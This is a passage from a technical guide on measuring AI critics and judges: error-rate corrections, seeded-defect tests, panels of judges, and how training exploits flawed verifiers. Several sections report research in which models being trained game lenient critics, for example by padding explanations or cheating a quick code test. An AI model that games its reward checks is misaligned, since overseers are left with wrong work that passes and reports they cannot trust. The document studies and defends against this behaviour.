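Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978), to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for model judges. If a reviewer with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 approves 72% of patches, then *p* = 0.42/0.6 = 0.7. The other 30% of patches are wrong, and the reviewer approves 30% of those, so 0.09/0.72 = 12.5% of the approved patches are wrong.

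The correction works well when *t* and *f* are far apart. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a paper had made similar points. In a labeled sample, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 different ones, so *t* was 0.87 and *f* was 0.03. The researchers then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs. The labeled sample contained no pairs of human reviewers, so they had to assume that the same error rates applied to those pairs.

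As *t* approaches *f*, the acceptance rate depends less on *p*. For a reviewer with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, an increase in *p* from 0.6 to 0.7 raises *a* by 6 percentage points. For a reviewer with *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.85, the same increase raises *a* by only 1 point, which is easily lost in random variation. If the second reviewer approves 97% of one week's patches by chance, the formula gives *p* = 1.2, which is impossible. When *t* equals *f*, the acceptance rate is the same whatever *p* is, so the formula divides by zero.

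Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/*J*², so halving *J* means collecting about four times as much data for the same precision. *J* can be very low in practice. When Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions, *J* was 0.09, and the uncertainty range included zero. On Qwen 2.5 7B's answers in the same subject, *J* was 0.38. Error rates measured on one generator may therefore be badly wrong for another. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing them led to the wrong model being rated better, with high confidence.

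Fiedler got more stable results from a method called PPI++, which starts from a sample of outputs that people have labeled:

estimated *p* = share correct in the sample + λ · (*a* for all outputs − *a* in the sample)

Suppose engineers check 100 patches and find 60 correct. The reviewer approved 66 of those 100 but 72% of all patches, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average. With λ = 0.5, the method adds half of that 6-point difference to the engineers' 60%, so the estimate becomes 63%. The method chooses λ to minimize the estimate's variance, so if the critic is nearly useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the engineers' count. However, each generator needs its own labeled sample.

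The correction also depends on *t* and *f* being current. In the earlier example, the reviewer's acceptance rate could have risen from 66% to 72% either because *p* rose to 0.7 or because *f* rose to 0.45. With the old value of *f*, the formula gives *p* = 0.7 in both cases, so the reviewer's decline would be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

### Checking only accepted or only rejected work

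To measure *t* and *f*, people have to examine both the work the critic accepted and the work it rejected. Suppose the reviewer approves 900 of 1,000 patches, and engineers check all 900 and find 18 wrong. They now know that 2% of the approved patches are wrong, but not whether the reviewer's decisions affected that percentage.

If all 100 rejected patches were wrong, the agent wrote 118 wrong patches and the reviewer stopped 100 of them, so *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.15. If only 2 of the rejected patches were wrong, the agent wrote 20 wrong patches and the reviewer approved 18 of them. Then *t* and *f* are both 0.9, which means the reviewer approves wrong patches as often as correct ones, and most approved patches are correct only because the agent writes few wrong ones.

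Checking only the rejected patches has the opposite problem, because it shows how often the reviewer's objections were justified but not how many wrong patches the reviewer accepted. Many teams check only the rejections, because a flagged problem prompts someone to look.

A team can instead check a random sample from each group and scale up. Suppose engineers check 90 of the 900 approved patches and find 2 wrong, then check 50 of the 100 rejected patches and find 30 wrong. Scaling up gives about 20 wrong patches among those approved and 60 among those rejected, so *f* is about 25%, and the same calculation puts *t* at about 96%. But finding 2 wrong patches in a sample of 90 is compatible with about 2 to 70 wrong patches among the 900, so the true *f* could be anywhere from 4% to 54%. When most approved work is correct, random checks find few errors, so estimating *f* precisely takes many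 checks.

### When a change in the rate is a warning

A change in the acceptance rate can still be a useful warning. Since *a* depends only on *p*, *t* and *f*, a shift too large to be explained by chance means that at least one of them has changed. If the agent and the mix of tasks have stayed the same, the critic is the most likely cause. Its provider may have updated the model, or someone may have edited its prompt or lowered its effort setting.

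A more reliable version of this alarm is to have the reviewer periodically rejudge a stored batch of old patches, which don't need to be labeled correct or incorrect. Because the patches stay the same, *p* can't change, so any shift in the acceptance rate beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the reviewer.

A sudden jump to nearly 100% or nearly 0% often means that something around the critic has broken, as in the proof system that rejected everything because it counted crashes as objections. Smaller drops are also a reason to check the critic. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test suite for coding agents that revive old software. Its developers found 28 defects in their own verifiers, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted wrong work. They had at first blamed the model for all but one of the 28. Part of the imbalance may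 arise because people investigate surprising rejections but usually don't notice wrong acceptances.

A stable rate is weak evidence that the critic is fine, especially when most work is correct. With *p* at 0.9, a rise in *f* from 0.10 to 0.30 triples the number of wrong patches released but raises the acceptance rate by only 2 points. For a team with 1,000 patches a week, chance alone can change the rate by up to about 2.6 points from one week to the next.

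### Planting known defects

Natural errors are scarce among approved work, so a team may do better to place known errors, called seeded defects, among real work and see whether the critic catches them. To make one, an engineer copies a patch that is known to be correct and introduces a single fault, such as a deleted permission check. The critic judges the original and the faulty copy separately, and the fault counts as caught only if the critic approves the original and rejects the copy. Without the original, a critic that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

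When a test plants errors in existing work, someone has to check that the original has none. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test that planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and counted every other finding as a false alarm. A reviewer therefore lost points for correctly reporting a flaw that was already in the original.

The team should choose at random which patches get a fault, where the fault goes and when the patch enters the queue. If planted faults always arrive on Friday or always sit in the last file, the test may measure how well the critic recognizes a test rather than how well it finds faults. Patches with planted faults should also go through the same conversation format as real work, since some leniency appears only when a model judges its own output. A variant of the test uses tasks that no answer can pass, so any approval is a mistake.

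The most informative faults lie close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable. In *Veritas* (2026), an auditor model reads a checker's code and lists the points where the checker's decision could change. For each point, it writes a near miss that should fail and an equivalent solution that should pass, then runs the real checker on both. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, this exposed 33 tasks whose official checker accepted an agent that did almost the right thing, though it rejected one that did nothing. On 24 more tasks, the checker's database comparison passed an agent that did nothing. *Veritas* also tested the auditor on one checker written to be correct and one with a planted fault.

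Even if a critic catches every seed, it may still miss some errors of the same kind. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it misses none of *n* seeds is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score still allows at 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Seeds, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
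| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger samples, the upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score is close to 3/*n*. A single miss among 60 seeds raises the limit from 5% to about 8%. If the 60 seeds cover six kinds of fault, with ten of each, a perfect score still allows a miss rate of up to 26% for any one kind. The test needs a similar number of clean versions, because they are used to estimate *t*.

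### What planted defects have revealed

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) planted 120 defects in correct solutions to engineering problems. Half changed one digit of an intermediate result, and the other half misstated a rule or formula without changing any number. For example, a solution might wrongly define a channel's hydraulic radius as perimeter divided by area, instead of area divided by perimeter, but still calculate it correctly. Four model judges saw each altered step and, separately, the same step unaltered.

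| Judge | Digit slips caught | Misstated rules caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43 of 60 | 16 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

MiMo-V2.5-Pro gave no reply for nine of the misstated rules. None of the judges objected to an unaltered step, so they missed defects because they were too lenient. Their scores depended heavily on the kind of defect. A team that planted only digit slips would conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 catches 72% of errors, but the figure would be 13% if the team planted only misstated rules.

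The same study separately tested judges on mistakes that models had made on their own. Engineers had labeled the steps of 300 solutions, and three judges reviewed some of the steps that didn't match the reference solution. Excluding solutions by one older model, each judge accepted 90–97% of the wrong steps it saw. The judges did not favor their own model families.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the 13–28% of digit slips that judges missed in the planted test. The panel of judges was partly different, and the natural steps went to the judges only after an automatic comparison had failed to match them. Still, the gap is large, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took part in both tests.

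*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared planted and natural faults using the same auditors and instructions. It collected 16 small research projects by AI agents, each with code, logs and a report. Nine were sound, five had a planted fault and two had a natural one. Three model auditors reviewed the projects repeatedly, and each caught all five planted faults every time. But one of them, Claude Sonnet, missed one of the natural faults in all six attempts, while the other two caught it every time. The project's code divided the errors for each segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset. The program ran normally, but every reported error figure was wrong.

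This result rests on only two natural faults, which the researchers labeled themselves, so it can't establish how much harder natural faults are in general. Sonnet caught planted faults in 30 out of 30 attempts, but those attempts covered only five different faults, and repeating a test on the same fault mostly measures consistency. Counting each seed as independent evidence would suggest a miss rate below 10%, whereas a perfect score on five faults allows a rate of up to 45%.

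*From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a larger test that used claims from research papers. An ordinary program that recomputed the claims detected all 553 seeded faults, while two model judges given the same evidence detected 62% and 58%. None of the three raised a false alarm on 19 valid controls. In an additional test with three faults in working code, both judges caught all three. A team that had run only that test would have seen no difference between the judges and the program.

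*VerifierBench* shows why seeds need valid counterparts. Its 4,993 test cases include 3,427 faulty solutions and 1,566 valid ones, most of which solve the task in a different form or by a different route. The checking programs written by 19 models rejected 79–96% of the faulty solutions but accepted only 21–70% of the valid ones. Most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. About a third of the programs in one batch by GPT-6 Astra did so, and each would have scored perfectly on a test with only faulty solutions. On coding tasks, the programs written by 17 of the 19 models let through none of the deliberate attacks, yet their *J* ranged from −0.26 to 0.77.

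One clean version per fault may not be enough, either. In one banking task, the checking program's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless lookup, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. In other tasks, the models had tested their checking programs before submitting them, but only on solutions that happened to satisfy an unnecessary requirement in those programs. A good set of clean cases for a code reviewer would therefore include correct patches that fix the same bug in different places and styles.

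### Why planted defects can flatter a critic

A planted fault is usually a small change to work that was otherwise right, so the surrounding text often contradicts it. If someone changes one digit in a calculation, the next line no longer follows. When a model makes a mistake by itself, it tends to build on it. An agent working from the false assumption that the web framework checks permissions by default will leave out the check, write tests that don't look for it and describe the patch as secure. The reviewer then sees consistent work with no obvious sign of the mistake.

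Gull and colleagues partly avoided this problem in a test of human experts. They planted errors in the templates that generate the engineering problems, and carried most of them through the calculation, the written steps and the answer. The experts knew that some templates contained planted errors but not which ones. They rejected every planted error they reviewed, 60 out of 60. Among the real templates, human experts rejected about 10% of those that a panel of three models had already passed. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that natural flaws can survive a screen by several models.

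Whoever plants the faults can only plant ones they can think of. A model from the critic's own family will probably leave out errors that the family fails to detect, and those are the ones most likely to pass in production. Real mistakes by other models, which made up most of the bugs in Mahmud's hardware test, are a better source. So are bugs that reached users, although a set made only of bugs the critic missed would understate the critic's performance.

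Planted defects can also be harder to catch than most natural errors. Engineers found 178 wrong steps in solutions with correct answers, and 175 of them were calculation slips. Misstated rules that leave the numbers intact are therefore rare in such solutions, so a judge's poor score on them is weak evidence of how many errors it lets through overall. A team could get a better estimate by weighting the results by how common each kind of fault is, but it can learn those proportions only by examining natural errors.

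If the *f* used in the correction is too low, the result can greatly understate how many approved patches are wrong. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of patches and has *t* = 0.95. If a test with seeded defects gives *f* = 0.05, the formula gives *p* = 94%, and only 0.3% of the approved patches are wrong. But if the reviewer's *f* on the agent's real mistakes is 0.5, *p* is 89%, and 6% of the approved patches are wrong, about twenty times as many.

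## Testing a critic before and during training

The tests in the previous section estimate how many wrong outputs get past a gate. A critic that supplies the reward in GRPO training mainly needs to rank outputs well, as does one that picks the best of several candidates.

### Ranking errors and bias

Selection error is the chance that a critic scores the worse of two outputs higher, counting a tie as half an error. A critic that guesses has a selection error of 0.5. Suppose engineers collect 200 pairs of patches and know which patch in each pair is better. If the critic scores the worse patch higher in 30 pairs and gives equal scores in 20, its selection error is (30 + 10)/200, or 0.2. The sign of a critic's bias shows whether it scores outputs above their true quality on average (lenient) or below it (strict).

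In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues tested whether these two measures predict how training turns out. They chose a task small enough for a program to compute the true reward exactly. A model had to explain why a security gate had allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Each gate applied a list of rules to ten features, such as the user's role and whether the data contained passwords. The features had only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the program could find every minimal set of features enough to settle a decision. The true score, which they call faithfulness, rises when an explanation cites a complete reason and falls when it cites features that made no difference.

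They then built seven kinds of flawed critic:

- The outcome-only critic checks that the explanation names the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency critic checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, but doesn't penalize extra ones.
- The recall-only critic checks how much of a complete reason the explanation cites, and also ignores extra features.
- The noisy critic randomly misreads which features the explanation cites.
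- The coarse critic can't tell certain similar features apart.
- The stale critic works from a copy of the gate with one rule missing.
- The model judge uses Claude Haiku to read the explanation and list the features it cites.

To measure selection error, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each critic explanations of known quality, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each critic for 150 steps. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two training runs.

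| Critic used in training | Selection error | Bias | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Coarse | 0.04 | Lenient | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | 0.07 | Strict | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | 0.09 | Strict | 0.865 |
| Noisy (15% misread) | 0.19 | Strict | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Recall-only | 0.19 | Lenient | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.21 | Lenient | 0.667, 0.639 |
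| Outcome-only | 0.45 | Lenient | 0.714 |

In one run, the sufficiency critic's final score was 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, because citing nearly every feature is always enough to determine the decision. One late explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered. The explanations didn't get longer, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the problem.

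The outcome-only critic failed in a different way, by usually giving all the responses to a prompt the same score. Nearly every explanation named the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. This critic had the highest selection error but did less damage than the sufficiency critic, because it rarely changed the model. A team can spot the problem in a short pilot run by counting the steps on which all the scores are equal.

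The model judge did no measurable harm. It scored the first training outputs well above their true quality, so the researchers had informally expected the model being trained to exploit it. However, its selection error was low, and training with it ended at 0.865, against an average of 0.871 with the exact reward. The judge was strict on the test explanations but lenient on those early outputs, so whether a critic is too strict or too lenient can depend on the text it scores. This result comes from one judge and one run.

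### What did not replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues summarized the original runs with a formula:

loss of true quality ≈ β · *s* · *u*

Here *s* is the selection error, *u* is the share of training steps on which the scores differed, and the loss is relative to training with the exact reward. β was 1.81 for lenient critics and 0.77 for strict ones, so the same ranking error caused about 2.3 times as much loss when the critic was lenient. They calculated the selection errors after the original runs but before repeating the experiment, so only the repeat tests the formula's predictions.

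The repeat used different training software, two models and several settings. The sufficiency critic again lowered true quality in all ten comparisons, clearly in seven. But the losses were smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. In one comparison, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311, but the actual loss was 0.084. The new values of β were 0.57 and 0.18. Lenient critics still did more damage for the same ranking error, but the uncertainty range for the ratio was 1.0 to 10.5. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller losses, including the number of trainable weights and their numerical precision, but none accounted for the difference.

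The noisy and recall-only critics show why a team should look at the sign as well. Their selection errors were almost equal, and in the original runs they lowered quality by similar amounts. In the repeat, the strict, noisy critic lowered quality by only 0.018, while the lenient, recall-only critic lowered it by 0.122. Together, the two measures predicted fairly well which critics a model would exploit, but not how much quality it would lose.

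The test also depends on its examples. It exposed the sufficiency critic's flaw because the researchers had included padded explanations. A team that didn't think of padding could have missed the flaw, just as a team using seeded defects can miss the kinds it doesn't think to seed.

### Predicting which weakness a model will exploit

A critic may be known to accept many kinds of worthless answers, and training doesn't always find the kind the critic accepts most readily. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which kind training would find by measuring beforehand how often the starting model produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of the two "exposure".

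Suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of patches with one kind of fault, but the agent writes only one such patch in a thousand. The reviewer accepts 30% of patches with another fault, and the agent writes one of those in every fifty. The reviewer would then approve patches with the second fault more than six times as often as patches with the first, so training would probably reinforce the second fault sooner, even though the reviewer accepts it less readily.

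Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems against seven judges. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the weakness with the highest exposure. The weakness with the highest false acceptance rate came first in only 6. Judges' accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation poorly. For example, the more accurate of two related judges was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate one was exploited in only one.

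Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most answers to a problem are wrong and rejected, a worthless answer that the critic approves scores well above the group average, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. On easy problems, it is one of many approved answers and gets a much smaller boost.

Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first weakness takes over. In several runs, another weakness with a higher false acceptance rate later caught up with it or replaced it. Fixing one weakness may therefore only delay exploitation. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the weakness that had come first in two earlier runs, exploitation of a different one started 10 and 20 steps later.

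The method also covers only weaknesses that the team already knows about. The original model almost never produced the worthless answers, so the researchers had to add them to its earlier training data. Without that addition, the model did not exploit the critic. The experiments therefore show how to rank known weaknesses, but not how likely a model is to discover one unaided.

### Why testing during training needs outside labels

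Tests made before training cover only the starting model's outputs. Training logs can't show what the critic misses later, for much the same reason that an acceptance rate can't. Suppose a critic never looks for a permission check, and some of the patches it approves lack one. It gives the same verdicts as it would if those patches were all correct, so the agent gets the same rewards, and training proceeds the same way and produces the same logs.

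*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves from this observation that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. Any monitor would raise alarms equally often whether or not the errors existed. More detailed logging doesn't help, because the record contains no information about correctness beyond the critic's verdicts. The proof rules out guaranteed detection, but signals such as the self-internalization gap described earlier could still provide useful hints.

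The team therefore needs some labels from outside the loop. Success on the whole task is an obvious choice, but it can mislead when the critic judges only one part.

### How a good critic can seem to fail

Suppose a critic looks only at whether a patch has the right permission checks, but a patch must also fix the bug to succeed. To test the critic during training, the team calculates its AUC, the chance that it scores a random successful patch above a random failed one. A failed patch may lack a permission check, or have all the right checks but not fix the bug.

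Let *q* be the share of failures that already satisfy the component being tested, in this case the permission checks. (This is a different quantity from the *q* used earlier for wrong deliveries.) A randomly chosen failure lacks a permission check with probability 1 − *q*. Let *A*_own be the chance that the critic scores a success above a failure of this kind, which is the kind it is supposed to catch. With probability *q*, the failure has the checks but doesn't fix the bug, and *A*_cross is the chance that the critic scores a success above one of those. Adding the two cases gives

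AUC = (1 − *q*)·*A*_own + *q*·*A*_cross

For a perfect permission checker, *A*_own is 1, but *A*_cross is 0.5 because both patches have the right checks and get the same score. Its AUC is therefore 1 − *q*/2. If 20 of 100 failures have the right checks, the AUC is 0.9. If training teaches the agent to add permission checks and 95 of 100 failures now have them, the AUC falls to 0.525, barely better than guessing, even though the critic still checks permissions perfectly.

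Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) derive this formula in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* and call the effect "on-policy audit collapse". They demonstrate it on grade-school math problems, where an answer counts as a success only if it is correct and the model has put it in a box. A critic checks the format.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the right format | 42% | 98% |
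| Answers that succeeded | 30% | 65% |
| Failures in the right format (*q*) | 16% | 96% |
| Format critic's AUC for overall success | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Format critic's *A*_own | 0.997 | 0.995 |

After training, the critic still scored a successful answer above a badly formatted one 99.5% of the time. An exact program that looked for the box showed almost the same fall in AUC as the critic, from 0.922 to 0.519. The model had learned the format, which made the critic appear to have failed the test.

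An AUC this close to 0.5 doesn't measure how well the critic does its own job when *q* is this high. With *q* at 0.96, badly formatted answers make up only 4% of the failures, so the AUC could be 0.506 whether the critic always catches them or never does. A critic that the model is exploiting can also produce an AUC this low, so a team can't tell from the AUC alone which problem it has.

A critic's AUC can fall early in training. In a separate task, models designed engines and a critic judged whether the designs could be built. In two of four runs, the critic's AUC fell close to 0.5 within the first 250 of 1,500 training steps. In a run that didn't reward buildable designs, *q* hardly changed and the AUC stayed high.

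Choosing between critics by this AUC can favor the worse one. For example, a critic that is worse than the perfect permission checker might have an *A*_own of 0.8, because it misses some absent checks, and an *A*_cross of 0.7, because it also responds to general code quality. The perfect checker has the higher AUC when *q* is 0.2 (0.90 against 0.78) but the lower one when *q* is 0.95 (0.53 against 0.71). Similarly, in the engine task, an imperfect critic scored 0.532 while an exact program scored 0.515.

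### Refreshing a critic that was not broken

A team that sees the AUC fall may retrain the critic on the generator's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this refresh on a task where language models designed programs for analyzing heart recordings. A small critic predicted whether each program met the required speed and memory limits. Before any refresh, this critic perfectly distinguished programs that met the limits from those that didn't on outputs from the original generators. The researchers tried two types of critic, a neural network and a set of decision trees, on programs by two language models, Llama and Phi.

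The table shows how well each critic could still tell programs within the limits from those that exceeded them. The first number in each cell is for Llama's programs and the second for Phi's.

| Refresh data | Neural network, AUC | Decision trees, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No refresh | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| New outputs, labeled by overall success | 0.883, 0.908 | 0.567, 0.519 |
| New outputs, labeled by whether they met the limits | 0.999, 0.994 | 0.765, 1.000 |
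| The same, plus outputs from before training | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |

Labels for overall success did the most damage. They mark a program as bad if it stays within the limits but fails for another reason, so they train the critic to judge something other than the limits. Correct labels for the limits avoided this, but one critic still got much worse because the trained generators now produced few programs that exceeded the limits. Without such examples, a refresh can make a critic lose its ability to recognize such programs. Adding outputs from before training restored the missing examples and prevented the damage.

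When a pipeline used the damaged critics to help pick one of 16 programs, the share of picks that broke the limits also rose, from about 15% to between 16% and 21%. Most of that 15% was unavoidable because some sets of 16 contained no program within the limits.

Cieślak and Łubiński also calculated that an automatic rule that refreshed a critic on overall success whenever its AUC for success fell by at least 0.05 would have refreshed all four critics, although none needed it. A rule based on the limits, tested on a fixed reference set, would have refreshed none. These were small critics on one task with exact limits, and nobody has yet repeated the refresh experiment with a large language model as the critic. The formula for the AUC holds for any critic, but the size of the damage may differ in other settings.

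Refreshing the critic can help if the labels measure what it is supposed to judge. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained a reward model over four rounds on the generator's new outputs, with a larger model standing in for human raters. Overoptimization decreased from round to round. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample from every round. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Restarting the generator from its original weights each round was also safer than continuing from its latest weights, since generators that continued often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

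A useful refresh of the critic needs outside labels for the critic's own task and old examples of the failures it has to catch, unlike the self-labelled refresh described earlier.

### A testing schedule and its costs

For a critic that will supply a training reward, these results support the following schedule:

1. Before training, measure selection error and bias on pairs of outputs whose true order is known. Include padded, empty and partly correct outputs.
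2. Sample the starting generator and calculate the exposure of each known weakness, especially on hard tasks.
3. Run a short pilot and count the steps on which all the scores are equal.
4. At regular checkpoints, label a random sample of accepted outputs, with a separate label for each requirement. Rerun a fixed test set as well, to see whether the critic itself has changed.
5. Before refreshing a critic, test it on stored examples of its own type of failure. If it still catches them, look at recent failures of that type before deciding to retrain.

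The tests before training use little computation. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses for each starting model and set of problems, about 5% of what one training run generates, and used about 12 GPU-hours to test the judges. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, a full run took about 75 minutes on a laptop, so a 15-step pilot would take about 8 minutes. A pilot with a large model or a slow judge would take much longer. The tests mainly require people's time, to prepare outputs whose true order they know.

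Checkpoints need to be frequent, because in some of Lyu and colleagues' runs exploitation began by step 40 of 300. The exploitation rate described earlier used checkpoints 25 steps apart. At that interval, a 300-step run has 12 checkpoints, and labeling 100 accepted outputs at each means 1,200 labels. If an engineer needs five minutes per patch, that is 100 hours of work. If 10% of accepted patches are wrong, a sample of 100 estimates that share only to within about 6 percentage points.

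Testing one component takes more labeling as the generator improves at it. With *q* at 0.96, a team would have to label about 2,500 random failures to find 100 of the kind the critic is supposed to catch. Saving such failures from early in training avoids most of this labeling, but later ones may look different. In one test on unfamiliar engine requirements, a critic's *A*_own fell from 0.965 to 0.821.

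If a slower but more reliable automatic check exists, a team can also use it to correct rewards during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, using programming problems where the model had learned to get around a quick test in about a quarter of its answers. They ran the full test suite on up to a third of the answers that the quick test had accepted, starting with the problems where it had accepted the fewest. In a group of 16 answers, GRPO reinforces an accepted answer about four times as strongly when it is the only one accepted as when eight are, so catching a wrong answer helps most when few are accepted. They gave answers that failed the full suite a lower reward than answers that had failed the quick test.

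Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When Li and colleagues checked accepted answers at random, with the same penalty and budget rule, 46–56% of answers still involved cheating late in training, and this took about twice as many checks. On a number puzzle, targeted checks of 28% of accepted answers gave accuracy within about two points of checking them all. The targeted method depends on the stronger check being reliable. It also deliberately oversamples hard problems, so the team still needs the random samples in step 4 to estimate the critic's overall error rate.

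## Using several critics, or changing them over time

A team that doesn't want to depend on one critic can add more critics or replace the critic from time to time. Either approach helps only to the extent that the critics make different mistakes.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of wrong patches. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same patch only 0.1% of the time. Engineers who design backup systems rarely assume independence, because a single flood or bad batch of parts can disable every backup at once. They often use a common-cause model, which treats a share β of each component's failures as having a shared cause and the rest as independent. For *n* critics that each miss a share *m* of wrong patches,

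chance that all miss ≈ β·*m* + ((1 − β)·*m*)^*n*

If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors and 30% of those misses have a shared cause, all three will miss about 3% of errors (0.03 + 0.07³), thirty times the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent. The second reviewer lowers the joint miss rate from 10% to 3.5% and the third lowers it to 3.03%, but adding more cannot bring it below 3%. Halving the share of misses with a shared cause would lower the three-reviewer rate to about 1.6%, nearly as much as halving each reviewer's miss rate would.

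The classic evidence against assuming that separately written programs fail independently comes from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran them on a million inputs. The programs rarely failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence would predict, and as many as eight failed together on a few of them.

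### How many critics a panel is worth

When critics give scores, a team can average them. The formula given earlier for averaging scores under several principles also applies to *n* critics whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective panel size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ)

Five critics with a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent critics. Adding more critics raises this effective number, but it stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

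*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. In three of the four tasks, the models judged how sentences relate, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. In the fourth, they picked the better of two responses.

| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
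| The same, with other texts (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| Which response is better? (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

On the first task, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors could be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel's nine votes were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike. Five judges provided 90% of the panel's effective votes.

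Verga and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that panels of smaller models outperformed a single large judge. Kohli points out that they compared the panel with the average judge, which a panel can beat by canceling out individual judges' quirks. The best single judge is a demanding comparison, because a team needs labels to know which judge is best.

A panel can also beat all its members. *SynthAVE* (2026) found this with 21 judge configurations labeling data for online shops, even though the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding another prompt for the same model helped much less than adding a model from another family. The difference was smaller in Kohli's panel (about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them), where each of the three most similar pairs combined models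 from different companies. A team should therefore measure how often its critics fail together rather than infer it from who made them.

### What an average correlation hides

The effective panel size depends only on how pairs of critics overlap, so it isn't enough to predict how a gate will perform. Suppose two panels each have three reviewers, each reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 wrong patches, and each pair within a panel shares 35 misses. Both panels then have an effective size of 1.9.

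| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches missed by all three | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong patches missed by at least two | 45 | 105 |

If all three reviewers must approve, panel A releases 30 wrong patches and panel B releases none. If only a majority must approve, panel A releases 45 and panel B releases 105, slightly more than a single reviewer would.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlation can't determine how often all models fail together. When 67 models from 21 providers answered math problems, their pairwise correlations implied that all of them would fail on about 2.3% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. That is only 17 of 330 problems, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of them. The models were also solving problems, not judging answers, but a team can run the same check on critics by counting the known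 errors that every critic approves.

A team can't detect a mistake that all the critics share from their scores alone, even by examining every disagreement, because the scores would be the same if the overrated outputs really were better. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with an argument like the one Moya and colleagues make about training records.

### Voting rules

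Under the any-veto rule, also called unanimous approval, a single rejection blocks the output. The opposite rule lets an output through if any critic approves it, and majority voting is in between. The table applies these rules to three critics with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. In the last two columns, 30% of each critic's false acceptances and 30% of its false rejections have a shared cause.

| Rule | Wrong approved, independent | Correct rejected, independent | Wrong approved, shared causes | Correct rejected, shared causes |
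|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All must approve | 0.1% | 27% | 3.0% | 23% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| One approval is enough | 27% | 0.1% | 23% | 3.0% |

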